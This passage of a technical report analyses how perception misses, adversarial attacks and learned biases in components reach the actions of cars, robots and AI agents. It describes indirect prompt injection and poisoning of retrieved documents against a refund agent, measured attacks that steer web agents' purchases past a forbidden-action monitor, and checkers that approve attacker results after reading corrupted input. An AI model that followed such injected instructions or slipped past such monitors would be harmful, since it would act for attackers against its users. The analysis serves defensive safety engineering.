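A rough version is easy to add. Let q be the share of stopped cars that the detector misses in every frame. For those cars the dangerous sequence is certain, so

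M = q + (1 − q) × (9.98 × 10⁻⁵)

The other factors stay as they were:

| Share of stopped cars missed in every frame | Bound per frame | Hours per crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 125 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 |

If every stopped car were of the unusual kind, the bound would be 0.0022, about 10,000 times the published figure. Yet one such car in 1,000 adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate, far too little to detect in a test on 1,479 frames. A detector that missed each car in one frame out of 19 would have the same measured miss rate, 5.2 percent, as a detector that never saw 5.2 percent of cars. About one approach in 1.7 million would contain 14 misses with the first detector, compared with one in 19 with the second.

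Real detectors lie somewhere between. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show a distant car in the KITTI data that disappears for three frames and comes back, probably because it is far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. Trackers, too, often treat misses as independent. With an assumed miss rate of 5 percent and a starting probability of 99.9 percent that the car exists, three misses in a row cut that probability to 11 percent. When Motro and Ghosh let the tracker account for objects that stay undetectable for a while, the probability fell only to 87.5 percent. In their full test, this change raised the overall tracking score only slightly, from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weaker one. But these scores are averages over 281 vehicles, so they would hardly reflect the one car in 1,000 that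 matters here.

A two-state Markov chain can describe runs of misses without going to either extreme. In each frame the detector either finds the object or misses it, and the probability of a miss depends on what happened in the previous frame. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) sets the chain's parameters from the overall share of time in each state and the average time before a switch. *PEM* (2023) uses a separate chain for each external condition, which would fit ISCaP's split into normal and crowded scenes. For example, if the miss rate is the measured 5.2 percent and runs of misses last half a second on average, at least one approach in about 40 would contain 14 misses in a row. A supplier who reports only the miss rate leaves out the average length of a run, which determines whether the result is one in 40 or one in 1.7 million.

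An integrator can also drop the assumption and treat every missed frame as a crash. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025) did this in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, where they reused the stopped-car example with a camera-based detector and more varied road images. Even after they excluded two sets of conditions in which the detector was unreliable, the bound on its miss rate was 0.232. Multiplied by the exposure of 0.0022, this gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, or about 18 crashes an hour. If misses are independent, the 14-miss rule would have given a higher figure, about 9 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, because a detector this weak misses at least 14 of 55 frames in about 40 percent of approaches. The 40 percent is the chance of meeting the rule over a whole approach, while 0.232 is the chance of a miss in a single frame.

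### Requirements that trace back to the target

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York (2025) try to set out every step from a safety target for a car to numerical requirements for a machine learning model. Their example is a car that keeps itself in the centre of a highway lane at 31 metres a second, using a model that detects lane markings in camera images.

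| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Car | Stay within the safe area of the road, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | A sideways position error above 0.66 m may last at most 143 frames in a row; the permitted chance of breaking this limit is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | No reliance on earlier lane markings for more than 0.94 seconds |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 |

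The perception requirements limit both the size and the duration of an error, as the steering requires. The model's requirements omit the duration, and the steps that remove it are the weakest in the derivation. To derive the recall figure, Shahbeigi and colleagues set 0.798 as the maximum share of frames in which the model may report no lane, so that it will not do so for 94 frames in a row. The 94th power of 0.798 is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the failure probability they allow elsewhere in the calculation. The cap therefore appears to assume that frames are independent, and by itself it would accept a model that reports no lane in almost 80 percent of frames.

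For accuracy, Shahbeigi and colleagues do allow for correlation, by letting the failure rate grow by 5 percent with each frame. This gives a maximum initial failure rate of 0.027 and a required accuracy of 0.973. They then set the requirement at 0.889, which permits four times as many wrong frames. They justify this by protections elsewhere in the car and by validation results, but give no figures for either. The growth model is also flawed, because a rate that starts at 0.027 and grows by 5 percent a frame exceeds 1 after about 75 of the 143 frames. The full derivations are left to a later paper. Readers outside the project can follow the derivation from the system target to the component requirement, but they can't check the judgement that lowered the required accuracy to 0.889.

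Their rule for systematic failures is more useful. If a particular input reliably triggers a failure, they hold that developers must remove the failure, however improbable it is. Developers must also repeat the safety process if they find any reproducible failure in validation. Under this rule, finding one of the unusual cars during testing would stop the release, however small its effect on the average.

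An earlier example kept the time dimension in the component's requirement. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) required a detector to find pedestrians from 50 metres away and to miss each one in no more than one frame in five. They chose one in five because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. A recall of 80 percent would be a weaker requirement, because it would let the detector lose a pedestrian for a fifth of the approach in one stretch. They had no pipeline for following each pedestrian from frame to frame, so they could not test the requirement and instead measured a standard average miss rate over separate images. It was 29 percent for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47 percent for those between 50 and 75 pixels, in a dataset where most pedestrians were much closer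 than 50 metres.

Few other methods exist. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey, found little concrete work on tracing requirements through systems with learned components. AMLAS, York's process for assuring machine learning, sets out what developers should demonstrate but gives no detailed method for doing so. Each retraining can also break the link between the original requirement and the model's behaviour. The labels that define a miss can be unreliable too, according to the survey. In one experiment, people who labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, gave the same label only 81 percent of the time. Pedestrians are probably easier to label than web pages, but a required recall of 99 percent means little if the labels are less reliable than that.

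Engineers interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues described the same difficulties at their companies. One said that a requirement goes through several translations between the car's function and the training data, and that it is "easy for things to get lost somewhere". Another asked whether 100 percent recall would be good enough with 50 percent precision, which nobody can answer without knowing what the car does after a false alarm. Clients sometimes sent clear, precise requirements that were impossible to meet with the data they supplied. One interviewee warned that a slight flaw in a learned component can completely degrade the entire system. If so, dividing a budget in proportion to error rates will be wrong in the cases that matter most. Some teams eased the requirement on each component by adding redundant sensors and algorithms, which again helps only to the extent that their failures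 are independent.

### A retriever that omits a critical document

Salay and colleagues wrote this arithmetic for cars, but it can also be applied to documents. Suppose the refund agent's company issues notices that suspend the normal refund rules for certain products. If the retriever leaves out the relevant notice, the language model applies the normal rules and may pay a refund the company does not owe. The company will accept one wrong payment from this cause in every 10,000 requests. All the numbers in this example are invented.

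Exposure is the share of requests that depend on such a notice, say 2 percent. The harm rate is the share of omissions that lead to a wrong payment, say 50 percent, because in the other cases the general policy happens to give the right amount. The permitted omission rate is then

M ≤ 0.0001 / (0.02 × 0.5) = 0.01

The retriever must therefore find the notice in 99 percent of the requests that need one. Its recall over all requests does not show whether it meets this target, because 98 percent of requests do not need a notice.

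Wording plays the part that crowding plays for the detector. Let 90 percent of the affected customers name the product as the notice does, with an omission rate of 0.2 percent, while the rest describe it in their own words, with a rate of 12 percent. Then

M = (0.9 × 0.002) + (0.1 × 0.12) = 0.0138

This is over budget, and the customers who use their own words account for 87 percent of it. To show with 99 percent confidence that the omission rate is below 1 percent, the company would need 459 test requests with no omissions. The requests would have to cover many different notices, since 459 questions about one notice would only show that the retriever can find that one.

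The agent could make an omission less likely by searching several times with different wording. If each search had a 10 percent chance of missing the notice and the searches were independent, three searches would all fail in an average of one in 1,000 requests. But if someone forgot to add 2 percent of the notices to the searchable files, no wording would find those, and the omission rate could not fall below 2 percent for requests spread evenly over the notices.

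The method works for refunds because the company can list the ways a missing document leads to a wrong payment. Each factor is harder to estimate for an open-ended assistant that can read any file and use any tool. Nobody can say in advance which documents will be critical to tasks that no one has thought of yet, and sometimes a danger is apparent only from two documents together. Exposure shifts as users find new things to ask for. The harm rate changes whenever the integrator swaps the language model, because another model may detect that something is missing and request it.

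The residual R is the hardest term to carry over from cars to office assistants. For cars, Salay and colleagues suggest estimating it from a US catalogue of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same ways as human drivers. Office assistants have no comparable catalogue. A company can still set risk budgets for the actions it can list, such as payments and deletions, but most of the risk from everything else stays in R, and no one can calculate how much a better recall score reduces it.

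## Measuring how attacks on a perception component reach the system's actions

In a risk budget, engineers treat misperceptions as accidents that happen at some rate. But an attacker chooses the input, so a run of misses that would happen by chance once in a million approaches could happen to every car that passes a doctored sign. Engineers therefore need to know the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks in which the acting system does what the attacker wants. Researchers also use this name for component-level figures, such as the share of video frames in which a detector misses the sign, and the two numbers can differ greatly.

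### Attacks on images and documents

An *adversarial example* is an input altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. An *adversarial patch* changes only one part of an image but can change it completely, so an attacker can print it as a sticker. A *targeted* attack succeeds only if the model produces one particular wrong output, while an *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong output. The attacker has the model's weights in a *white-box* attack but not in a *black-box* attack. Black-box attackers usually prepare the attack on a public model and hope that it *transfers*, meaning that it also works on the intended model.

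*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two attacks that use malicious documents. In *document poisoning*, which the paper calls corpus poisoning, the attacker adds false evidence, such as a forged refund policy, to the files that a retriever searches. In *indirect prompt injection*, the retrieved file contains instructions, such as a line in a customer's letter that orders the agent to pay another account, and the language model follows them as if they came from the user. Ranking passages by closeness to the request does not screen for either attack.

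### How much of an attack gets through

Wu and colleagues, who represent web agents as graphs, also proposed a way to measure attacks on them, the Agent Robustness Evaluation framework (ARE). It gives each arrow e in the graph a weight:

λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)]

The output that passes along the arrow in one run, such as a caption, is c. Its adversarial influence, AdvIn(c), is the highest attack success rate it could cause through any downstream component, assuming the attacker does not also interfere with those components. For a caption, AdvIn(c) is 1 if a language model that followed the caption perfectly would do what the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. The weight is the average of AdvIn(c) over many runs.

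In their example, an attack makes 80 percent of captions contain an instruction to pursue the attacker's goal, and the language model follows such captions half the time. Only 40 percent of attacks succeed, but the arrow from the captioner to the language model has a weight of 0.8 because an integrator could replace the language model with one that follows every caption. The arrow from the language model to the actions has a weight of 0.4 because 60 percent of the actions no longer serve the attacker, whatever happens next. The drop from 0.8 to 0.4 measures how much the language model reduces the attack's effect. The captioner's supplier could measure the 0.8 once, and it would apply to every agent that feeds the captioner the same kind of input.

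The weight is a worst case over downstream components but not over attacks, so a better attack on the captioner would raise the 0.8.

Wu and colleagues tested the framework with 200 tasks on imitation websites, choosing tasks that an agent could complete without interference. The attacker was an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who could slightly alter one photo in their own listing. The photo covered less than 5 percent of the page. The attacker's goals included making the agent put that product in the cart or believe that it was a different colour. Each run began on the page with the altered photo, so the success rates apply only when the agent reaches that page.

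These results are for models from 2024 and are now dated. The attack with access to the captioner's weights corrupted 92 percent of captions, but an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o did what the attacker wanted in only 31 percent of runs, compared with 67 percent for the older GPT-4V. An integrator who switched from GPT-4V to GPT-4o would have more than halved the attack success rate without changing the captioner.

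Wu and colleagues got mixed results from adding a component to check the agent's work. They tried an *evaluator*, which reviews a finished attempt and can send it back with comments for a second try, and a *value function*, which scores several possible actions before the agent takes one. Without either, attacks succeeded 31 percent of the time.

| Who read the corrupted caption | Success rate with an evaluator | Success rate with a value function |
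|---|---|---|
| Only the language model that acts | 25% | 26% |
| That model and the added component | 36% | 38% |
| Only the added component | 8% | 8% |

A checker with clean information stopped some attacks. A checker that read the same corrupted caption as the agent made the agent less safe than having no checker, because it approved more of the attacker's results and rejected some legitimate attempts with comments that steered the second try towards the attacker's goal. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which supposedly independent components fail for the same reason.

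The weights can also help estimate the upper limit of an attack's success against a design before anyone tries it. When the language model wrote its own captions, a black-box attack corrupted 38 percent of them. Wu and colleagues then considered an agent that compares the captioner's text with the language model's own caption. This check cut the original attack's success to nearly zero, but by the earlier measurement, an attacker who targeted the language model's captions might still succeed in up to 38 percent of runs.

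### Newer web agents

In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) found that that black-box attack no longer works on four newer open-weight models that can operate a computer from screenshots. When choosing one of five products in a mock online shop, the agent picked the attacker's product 20.7 percent of the time with an unaltered photo and 19.7 percent under the 2024 attack.

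Seip and Hein's own attack raised this to 83.7 percent. It makes changes to the product photo that people would hardly notice, so that the model's attention concentrates on the photo. (Attention determines how much each part of the input contributes to the output.) Averages for each combination of model and prompt style ranged from 64 to 99 percent. Writing "Choose this product" on the photo, which any shopper would see, gave a selection rate of only 35.5 percent. On a mock accommodation site with eight listings, the attack raised the selection rate from 11.2 to 50.5 percent. A monitor that looks for forbidden actions has nothing to flag, because the user asked the agent to buy something.

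These agents have no separate captioner. The image encoder and the language model are parts of one published model. Seip and Hein measured only the final choice, so their result gives the system's attack success rate but not how much of the attack each part let through.

To attack an agent built from a published model, an attacker needs the published model's weights but not the agent's. Seip and Hein tried the altered photos on four *fine-tuned* versions, which other developers had trained further. For three of them, the attack's success rate stayed within 2.6 percentage points of its rate on the original model. For the fourth, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, it fell from 94.4 to 57.8 percent with one style of prompt and from 80.8 to 35.0 percent with another. Further training can evidently reduce an inherited weakness, but an integrator has to test the fine-tuned model to find out whether it did.

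Results on two small commercial models, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite, stayed within a few points of the rate for unaltered photos. This is weak evidence about the strongest commercial agents, and it shows only that photos prepared on open models did not transfer. An attacker with the commercial models' weights might do much better.

### One encoder in many robots

The image encoders inside robot models are often public too. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), developers usually freeze the encoder's weights or adjust them only lightly, and altered images affect a robot mainly through the encoder.

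Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, tested how far an attacker could get with the encoder alone. Their targets were world action models, which learn to predict how a scene will change together with the robot's movements. They made a patch using a public encoder and six images from a single task, by searching for the pattern that shifted the encoder's output the most. They did not use the parts of the model that predict the scene or choose the movements. They then tested the patch on whole sets of simulated tasks, where it covered about 6.5 percent of the input image:

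| Robot model and set of tasks | Success without a patch | With a random patch | With the adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, 40 LIBERO tasks | 97.65% | 81.45% | 0% |
| FastWAM, 50 RoboTwin tasks | 90.86% | 79.20% | 0% |
| DreamWAM, first version, LIBERO | 97.50% | 84.55% | 1.45% |
| DreamWAM, second version, LIBERO | 97.70% | 86.10% | 1.00% |
| Motus, RoboTwin | 86.62% | 82.40% | 10.60% |

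The random patch covered the same part of the image, so blocking that part from view explains only a small part of the damage. The tests on DreamWAM and Motus reused the patches made for FastWAM's tests, without changes. Patches made with other researchers' methods on a different family of robot models barely transferred, and left FastWAM with a success rate of about 76 percent.

Lu and colleagues traced the effect through the encoder. Less than 1 percent of the change in the vectors lay outside the patch area before the encoder's attention layer, but 71 percent did afterward, because that layer mixes information from all over the image. The vectors also shifted in almost the same direction regardless of the scene, which explains why six images from one task were enough for all the others.

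The attack works only if the patch appears at the right place in the robot's image, and the attacker has to know how the robot arranges its camera views. When Lu and colleagues moved the same patch to the other corners, the robot succeeded in 93.5 to 95 percent of trials, about as often as with a random patch. A sticker on an object that moves through the picture would therefore be much less reliable than the patch in the table's results. They also report that when a real robot arm had to put a banana in a bowl, FastWAM's success fell from 92 percent to zero and DreamWAM's from 80 to 20 percent. But they write in the paper's ethics statement that all experiments took place in simulation, so the physical result needs clarification before anyone relies on it.

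The trials also count failed tasks without measuring harm. Missing a banana and dropping a pan of hot oil are both failures, but only the second is dangerous. Lu and colleagues found that the robot's commands recovered quickly after they removed the patch, but the physical effects of its earlier movements remained.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked the encoders of four open models that describe images. The encoder made up 1.6 to 18 percent of each model. They altered 1,000 photographs, asked the models for one-sentence descriptions, and used another language model to judge whether the meaning had changed. Untargeted attacks succeeded 93 to 99.8 percent of the time. Targeted attacks, which tried to make the model describe a different photograph, succeeded at most 47 percent of the time on the weakest model and about 2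 percent on the strongest.

A seller who wants an agent to buy a particular product needs a targeted attack, but someone who only wants a robot to stop working can use an untargeted one, such as TAPDreamer. Still, Zini and colleagues don't report how often random noise of the same strength changes the models' descriptions, so some of the descriptions might have changed without the attack. They also measured changes in what the models wrote, which may not change what the system does.

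The shared encoder makes it harder to divide responsibility. Three companies could each test their own robot's control software thoroughly and still sell robots that fail in front of the same patch. Using one robot to check another would not help much, because their errors would have a common cause. Switching to a larger model may not remove the weakness, since Zini and colleagues point out that the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL use the same encoder.

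The encoder's publisher is in the best position to repair it for everyone, but may not know who uses it or for what. A repaired encoder would produce different vectors, so each integrator would probably have to retrain the rest of the robot. The integrator chose the encoder and knows where the cameras point and what the arm can hit. It therefore seems reasonable to expect the publisher to measure how far a patch of a given size can shift the encoder's output and announce any weaknesses it finds, and the integrator to test the finished robot with patches made for that encoder. Whether the publisher of a free model could also be liable for the damage is a separate legal question.

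### Poisoned documents

For a retriever, the attack success rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(the poisoned document is retrieved) × P(the model follows it, if retrieved)

In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers with the help of retrieved documents. They measured retrieval and the final answer separately. They planted passages that argued for a wrong answer and tried 432 combinations of retriever, language model, document collection and other settings. Of the three retrievers, one matched words, one compared vectors, and one followed links between related documents in a graph. The language model could give the right answer, give the attacker's answer or decline to answer.

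The table shows the average effect of four changes, in percentage points:

| Change | Poisoned passage retrieved | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors instead of word matching | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| Graph instead of word matching | −17.0 | −14.3 |
| Five passages instead of two | +9.2 | Less than 4.4 either way |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | None, since retrieval comes first | +16.9 |

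The choice of language model affected the final answer more than any other factor, although it cannot affect what the retriever finds. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b declined to answer 8.0 points less often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and answered correctly 8.8 points less often. So about half of its additional wrong answers replaced refusals, and the other half replaced correct answers.

In the first row, vector search reduced the attacker's answers by 7.3 points. Keeping poisoned passages out could account for at most 4.0 of those points, so the language models must also have followed the poisoned passages less often when they received them. Vector search probably found better genuine passages to counter the false ones, since correct answers rose by 9.8 points. A retriever's supplier therefore has some influence over the second probability as well as the first.

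Clean evidence also helped when it came from a second source. Pereira and colleagues ran some tests with two copies of the document collection. Poisoning both copies instead of one raised the attack success rate by 6.2 points and lowered correct answers by 6.6 points. An integrator would have such a source if it kept official policies in a collection that customers and suppliers cannot edit, as long as the same forged document could not get into both collections.

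If the current policy ranks eleventh, the refund agent's language model receives it only if it is passed twenty passages instead of ten, but the extra passages also give a forged policy more chances to reach the model. Pereira and colleagues tried only two, three and five passages, so their results do not show which effect is larger at ten or twenty.

They also gave the attacker an advantage by writing each false passage for one question whose exact wording they knew, whereas someone who forges a refund policy has to guess what customers will ask. They measured answers, not actions, so for an agent that pays refunds there is a third probability to measure, that a wrong answer leads to a payment. Requiring approval for refunds above a certain amount would lower this probability even if the retriever and the language model stayed the same.

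### Stop signs that cars still obeyed

Several attacks that fooled a detector did not make a simulated car run a stop sign. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed altered stop signs from earlier research and filmed them at distances from 4 to 45 metres. They measured how often four detectors found each sign at each distance and fed these rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2 percent against the detector. But with five combinations of attack and detector, the car never ran the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

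Most of the published 71.2 percent average attack success rate did not come from the attack. The detector, YOLO v2, could not find even a normal stop sign from more than 20 metres away, and the average counts misses at those distances as successes for the attacker. Averaging the detector's results for the normal sign in the same way gives a miss rate of 66.4 percent, so the altered sign added only about 5 percentage points.

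The other attacks mostly worked at distances that did not affect whether the car could stop in time. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. The detector YOLO v3 often missed one altered sign at long range, but at 15 to 20 metres it still detected the sign in 90.4 percent of frames, so the tracker picked up the sign in time for the car to brake.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work best at the distances where the car has to decide, and the car ran the sign in about 70 percent of runs on average. The component-level rates would not have predicted this increase. The original attack with the 71.2 percent rate caused no violations at 25 mph, while a redesigned attack on YOLO v3 with a 70.4 percent rate caused violations in 40 percent of runs at 25 mph and in every run at 30 mph.

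The original zero may also understate the risk. The simulation dropped detections independently in each frame, at the rate measured for each distance. Real misses cluster in consecutive frames, which would make a tracker lose the sign more often. The result also does not carry over to people. In simulation, an earlier printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from detectors led to collisions in 47 percent of runs, and a redesigned shirt led to collisions in 82 percent.

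Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three of these attack methods on real cars. They drove four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 past altered stop signs and speed limit signs and checked whether the car displayed the sign to the driver. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, two worked in all three attempts and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent when the original papers tested how well the attacks transferred between recognition models.

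They think that one reason may be memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, and still had it a minute later, until they drove past its position. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once. If there are n independent moments, and the attack works with probability s at each, then

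P(hiding succeeds) = sⁿ

P(false sign succeeds) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With ten moments and s = 0.5, hiding a sign works about once in 1,000 attempts, and a false sign works 999 times in 1,000. An attack that succeeds 50 percent of the time against the component can therefore almost always fail or almost always succeed against the system, depending on its goal.

But memory doesn't explain which cars resisted. The one car without this memory, which forgot a stop sign 20 seconds after it disappeared, was never fooled. Both successful attacks were on stop signs, against a car that remembered them. The simpler explanation is that the researchers prepared the attacks on public detectors, and most did not transfer to the carmakers' own detectors. The tests also took place at 5 mph, the car park's speed limit. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at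 25 mph, so the car had far more chances to detect the sign than it would have on the road.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported signs that consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving. A low average attack success rate over several car models doesn't protect the owner of the one model that fails every time.

### Why the results differ

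The clearest difference between the systems is whether an attack must succeed once or many times in a row to affect their actions. A tracker or a sign memory protects against brief misses but can make brief false alarms worse. The shopping agent has neither and may click after reading a caption once, so a single corrupted caption can be enough. A robot constantly receives new images, but in the TAPDreamer tests the patch was in every image, so the robot had no clean view from which to recover.

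The system's reaction also matters when the perception error is certain. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studied how falsified data affects cars that share what their sensors detect. In a closed-loop test, where the car's reactions changed what it perceived next, a car that should have kept going braked on 9 of 12 roads and lost about half its speed within a second. When the researchers tried to make a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the lane, the car delayed braking in only 4 of 10 cases.

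Measuring an attack's effect also requires knowing how the system performs without one. In *ReasonBreak*'s (2026) driving tests, successful attacks added about three or four collisions. Their effect on how often the cars left the road was harder to measure because the cars often left it even without an attack. When a car is already on an unstable path, an attack can also hide one failure while causing another.

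Finally, results depend on how much freedom the attacker has. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested end-to-end driving models with a single patch meant to work in every scene. The patch lowered the driving score of one model, GTRS-Dense, by at most 3.3 percent. GTRS-Dense did much worse when the attacker could alter the camera image directly, so the patch's small effect came from the limits on the attack. Such limits may also explain why the 28 combinations failed on commercial cars. The carmakers had not published their detectors, so the attackers had to develop their attacks on other models. A carmaker that builds its next system on a public encoder would lose that protection, even if the new system made fewer mistakes in ordinary driving.

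## Measuring how learned biases reach the system's actions

A *learned bias* is a systematic difference in a component's output across groups of people, places or sources, caused by the training data or the model's design. It is present in every run, unlike an attack, which affects only the runs that an attacker targets.

Learned biases affect a system's actions in different ways. If a detector misses children more often than adults, it has *unequal error rates*. Each miss is an ordinary misperception that a tester can count, and it affects braking in the same way as any other. An image model can also have a *stereotyped association*, such as embedding photos of men closer to the word "doctor" than photos of women. There is no error to count, because a photo of a face doesn't show anyone's job. The association does harm when the acting system has to choose between people and has no better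 evidence.

### What an average hides

Suppose a detector misses 1.5 percent of the people in a group that makes up nine-tenths of pedestrians, and 6.5 percent of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is

(0.9 × 1.5%) + (0.1 × 6.5%) = 2.0%

The detector would pass a requirement of 98 percent recall, although it misses people in the smaller group more than four times as often as people in the larger group. Reading through its failures might not reveal the problem either, because in a test with 1,000 pedestrians, 13 or 14 of the 20 missed people would belong to the larger group.

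### Pedestrian detectors by age, gender and skin tone

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on street images from Europe and the United States. Two annotators labelled pedestrians as male or female and as child or adult, judging by appearance. For skin tone, the researchers used existing labels in the American images, because the European ones showed too few dark-skinned people. These are the average miss rates of the eight detectors:

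| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Light-skinned people | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark-skinned people | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The age gap is by far the largest, and every detector missed children more often than adults. The gap was proportionally larger in some of the better detectors. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2 percent of adults and 26.1 percent of children, a rate five times as high, while the much weaker PRNet missed 44.7 and 61.3 percent. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, so Faster R-CNN's miss rate in a test that pooled everyone would be about 5.9 percent, close to its rate for adults.

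Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they look smaller in the image. If so, a car would detect a child later than an adult, which can change what it does. A person's height in the image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance, so a detector that first finds a 1.7-metre adult at 50 metres would first find a 1.1-metre child at about 32 metres. At 40 km/h, the car in Salay and colleagues' stopped-car example needs about 35 metres to brake comfortably and stop four metres short, and about 22 metres to stop at all. It would brake comfortably for the adult but hard for the child. At a higher speed, it might stop in time only for the adult.

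The evidence on skin tone is contradictory. A 2019 study by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern found that detectors did worse on people with darker skin. Li and colleagues found an average difference of only 0.44 percentage points between light- and dark-skinned people, and the three detectors with a significant gap missed light-skinned people more often. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) nevertheless cites work by Li and colleagues as evidence that detectors miss darker-skinned people more, which the study's current figures do not support. The counts are also small. The night-time percentages imply that the night images included 119 dark-skinned people, of whom one detector, YOLOX, missed three.

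Researchers can't separate the effect of skin tone from those of lighting, clothing or distance using street photographs. Pathiraja and colleagues tested DETR, a newer type of detector, on photographs and in a driving simulator, where they could change the fog, the darkness or the pedestrian and keep the rest of the scene the same. They found that skin tone and body size affected detection, but the effect depended on which groups were in the scene. They also compared the confidence scores of correct detections. A detector may find two groups equally often but give one lower scores, and a braking rule with a confidence threshold would then ignore that group more often.

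In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians and found that posture also affects detection. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed people seen from the side 3.0 percentage points more often than people facing the car and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. People seen from the side are often crossing the road, so the detectors did worst on people who were especially likely to be in the car's path.

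### From single frames to whole approaches

A small gap in single frames can become a large one over a whole approach. In the stopped-car example, per-frame bounds of 0.067 in normal scenes and 0.110 in crowded ones led to bounds of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.06 × 10⁻³ on the dangerous sequence. If these were the figures for two groups of pedestrians, the detector would miss the second group 1.6 times as often per frame, but produce a dangerous sequence about 180 times as often.

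This disparity is illustrative, not measured. The figures are for cars, and the higher bound came from the few crowded frames. The factor of 180 also assumes that misses in successive frames are independent. If the detector missed the same people in every frame, the ratio would remain 1.6, but the dangerous sequence would occur in 6.7 and 11 percent of approaches, putting both groups in far more danger. To judge safety, an integrator therefore needs to know how long misses last for each group as well as the ratio between groups. Neither Li and colleagues nor Khoshkdahan and colleagues could measure that duration because they tested single images.

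### Robots that sorted faces

Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, tested whether stereotyped associations affect a robot's actions. They simulated a robot arm whose control method, CLIPort, contains an unmodified copy of CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and text into vectors that can be compared. In each trial, two blocks on a table carried passport-style photos of people who had classified their own race and sex. The robot received one of 62 commands to pack a block in a brown box, such as the "doctor block", the "criminal block" or, as a neutral comparison, the "person block".

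Across 1.3 million trials, the robot packed blocks with men's faces about 50 percent of the time and blocks with women's faces about 40 percent. To separate stereotypes from this general difference, Hundt and colleagues scaled each group's rate by the rate for white men and compared each command with the neutral one. The robot chose Black men about 10 percent more often when the command asked for a criminal, and Latino men about 10 percent more often when it asked for a janitor. It was less likely to choose women of any ethnicity as doctors, and more likely to choose Black and Latina women as homemakers.

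No face shows that someone is a criminal, so the robot should have packed neither block. It packed nothing in 33 percent of trials. Hundt and colleagues count these as successful refusals, but a robot that failed to find a match would also have packed nothing.

OpenAI's documentation for CLIP had warned integrators that any deployed use was out of scope and that the model needed testing for each specific task. Among the robotics papers that Hundt and colleagues found using CLIP, only the CLIPort paper mentioned unchecked bias, and it did so in an appendix. The robot's designers could have tested its commands in advance, which OpenAI could not have done for every robot.

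Hundt and colleagues did not test the same robot with a different image model, so their experiment does not show how much of the behaviour came from CLIP and how much from the robot's own training. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) provides separate evidence that CLIP's associations with faces vary by race and gender. It compared CLIP's vectors for faces with its vectors for descriptions taken from social psychology, and found that changes in facial expression had the most extreme effects for Black women.

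In robots that use a language model to plan, accurate perception can also lead to discrimination. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) put personal characteristics into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model and measured how likely it was to assign a harmful action in various robot tasks. The average probability was highest for people described as mute, "gypsy", blind, paralysed, having ADHD, or a child. A camera that correctly identified someone as blind would have given this planner the information it discriminated on. The model is old, so its probabilities are weak evidence about current planners, but an accurate label could still lead a planner to choose a discriminatory action.

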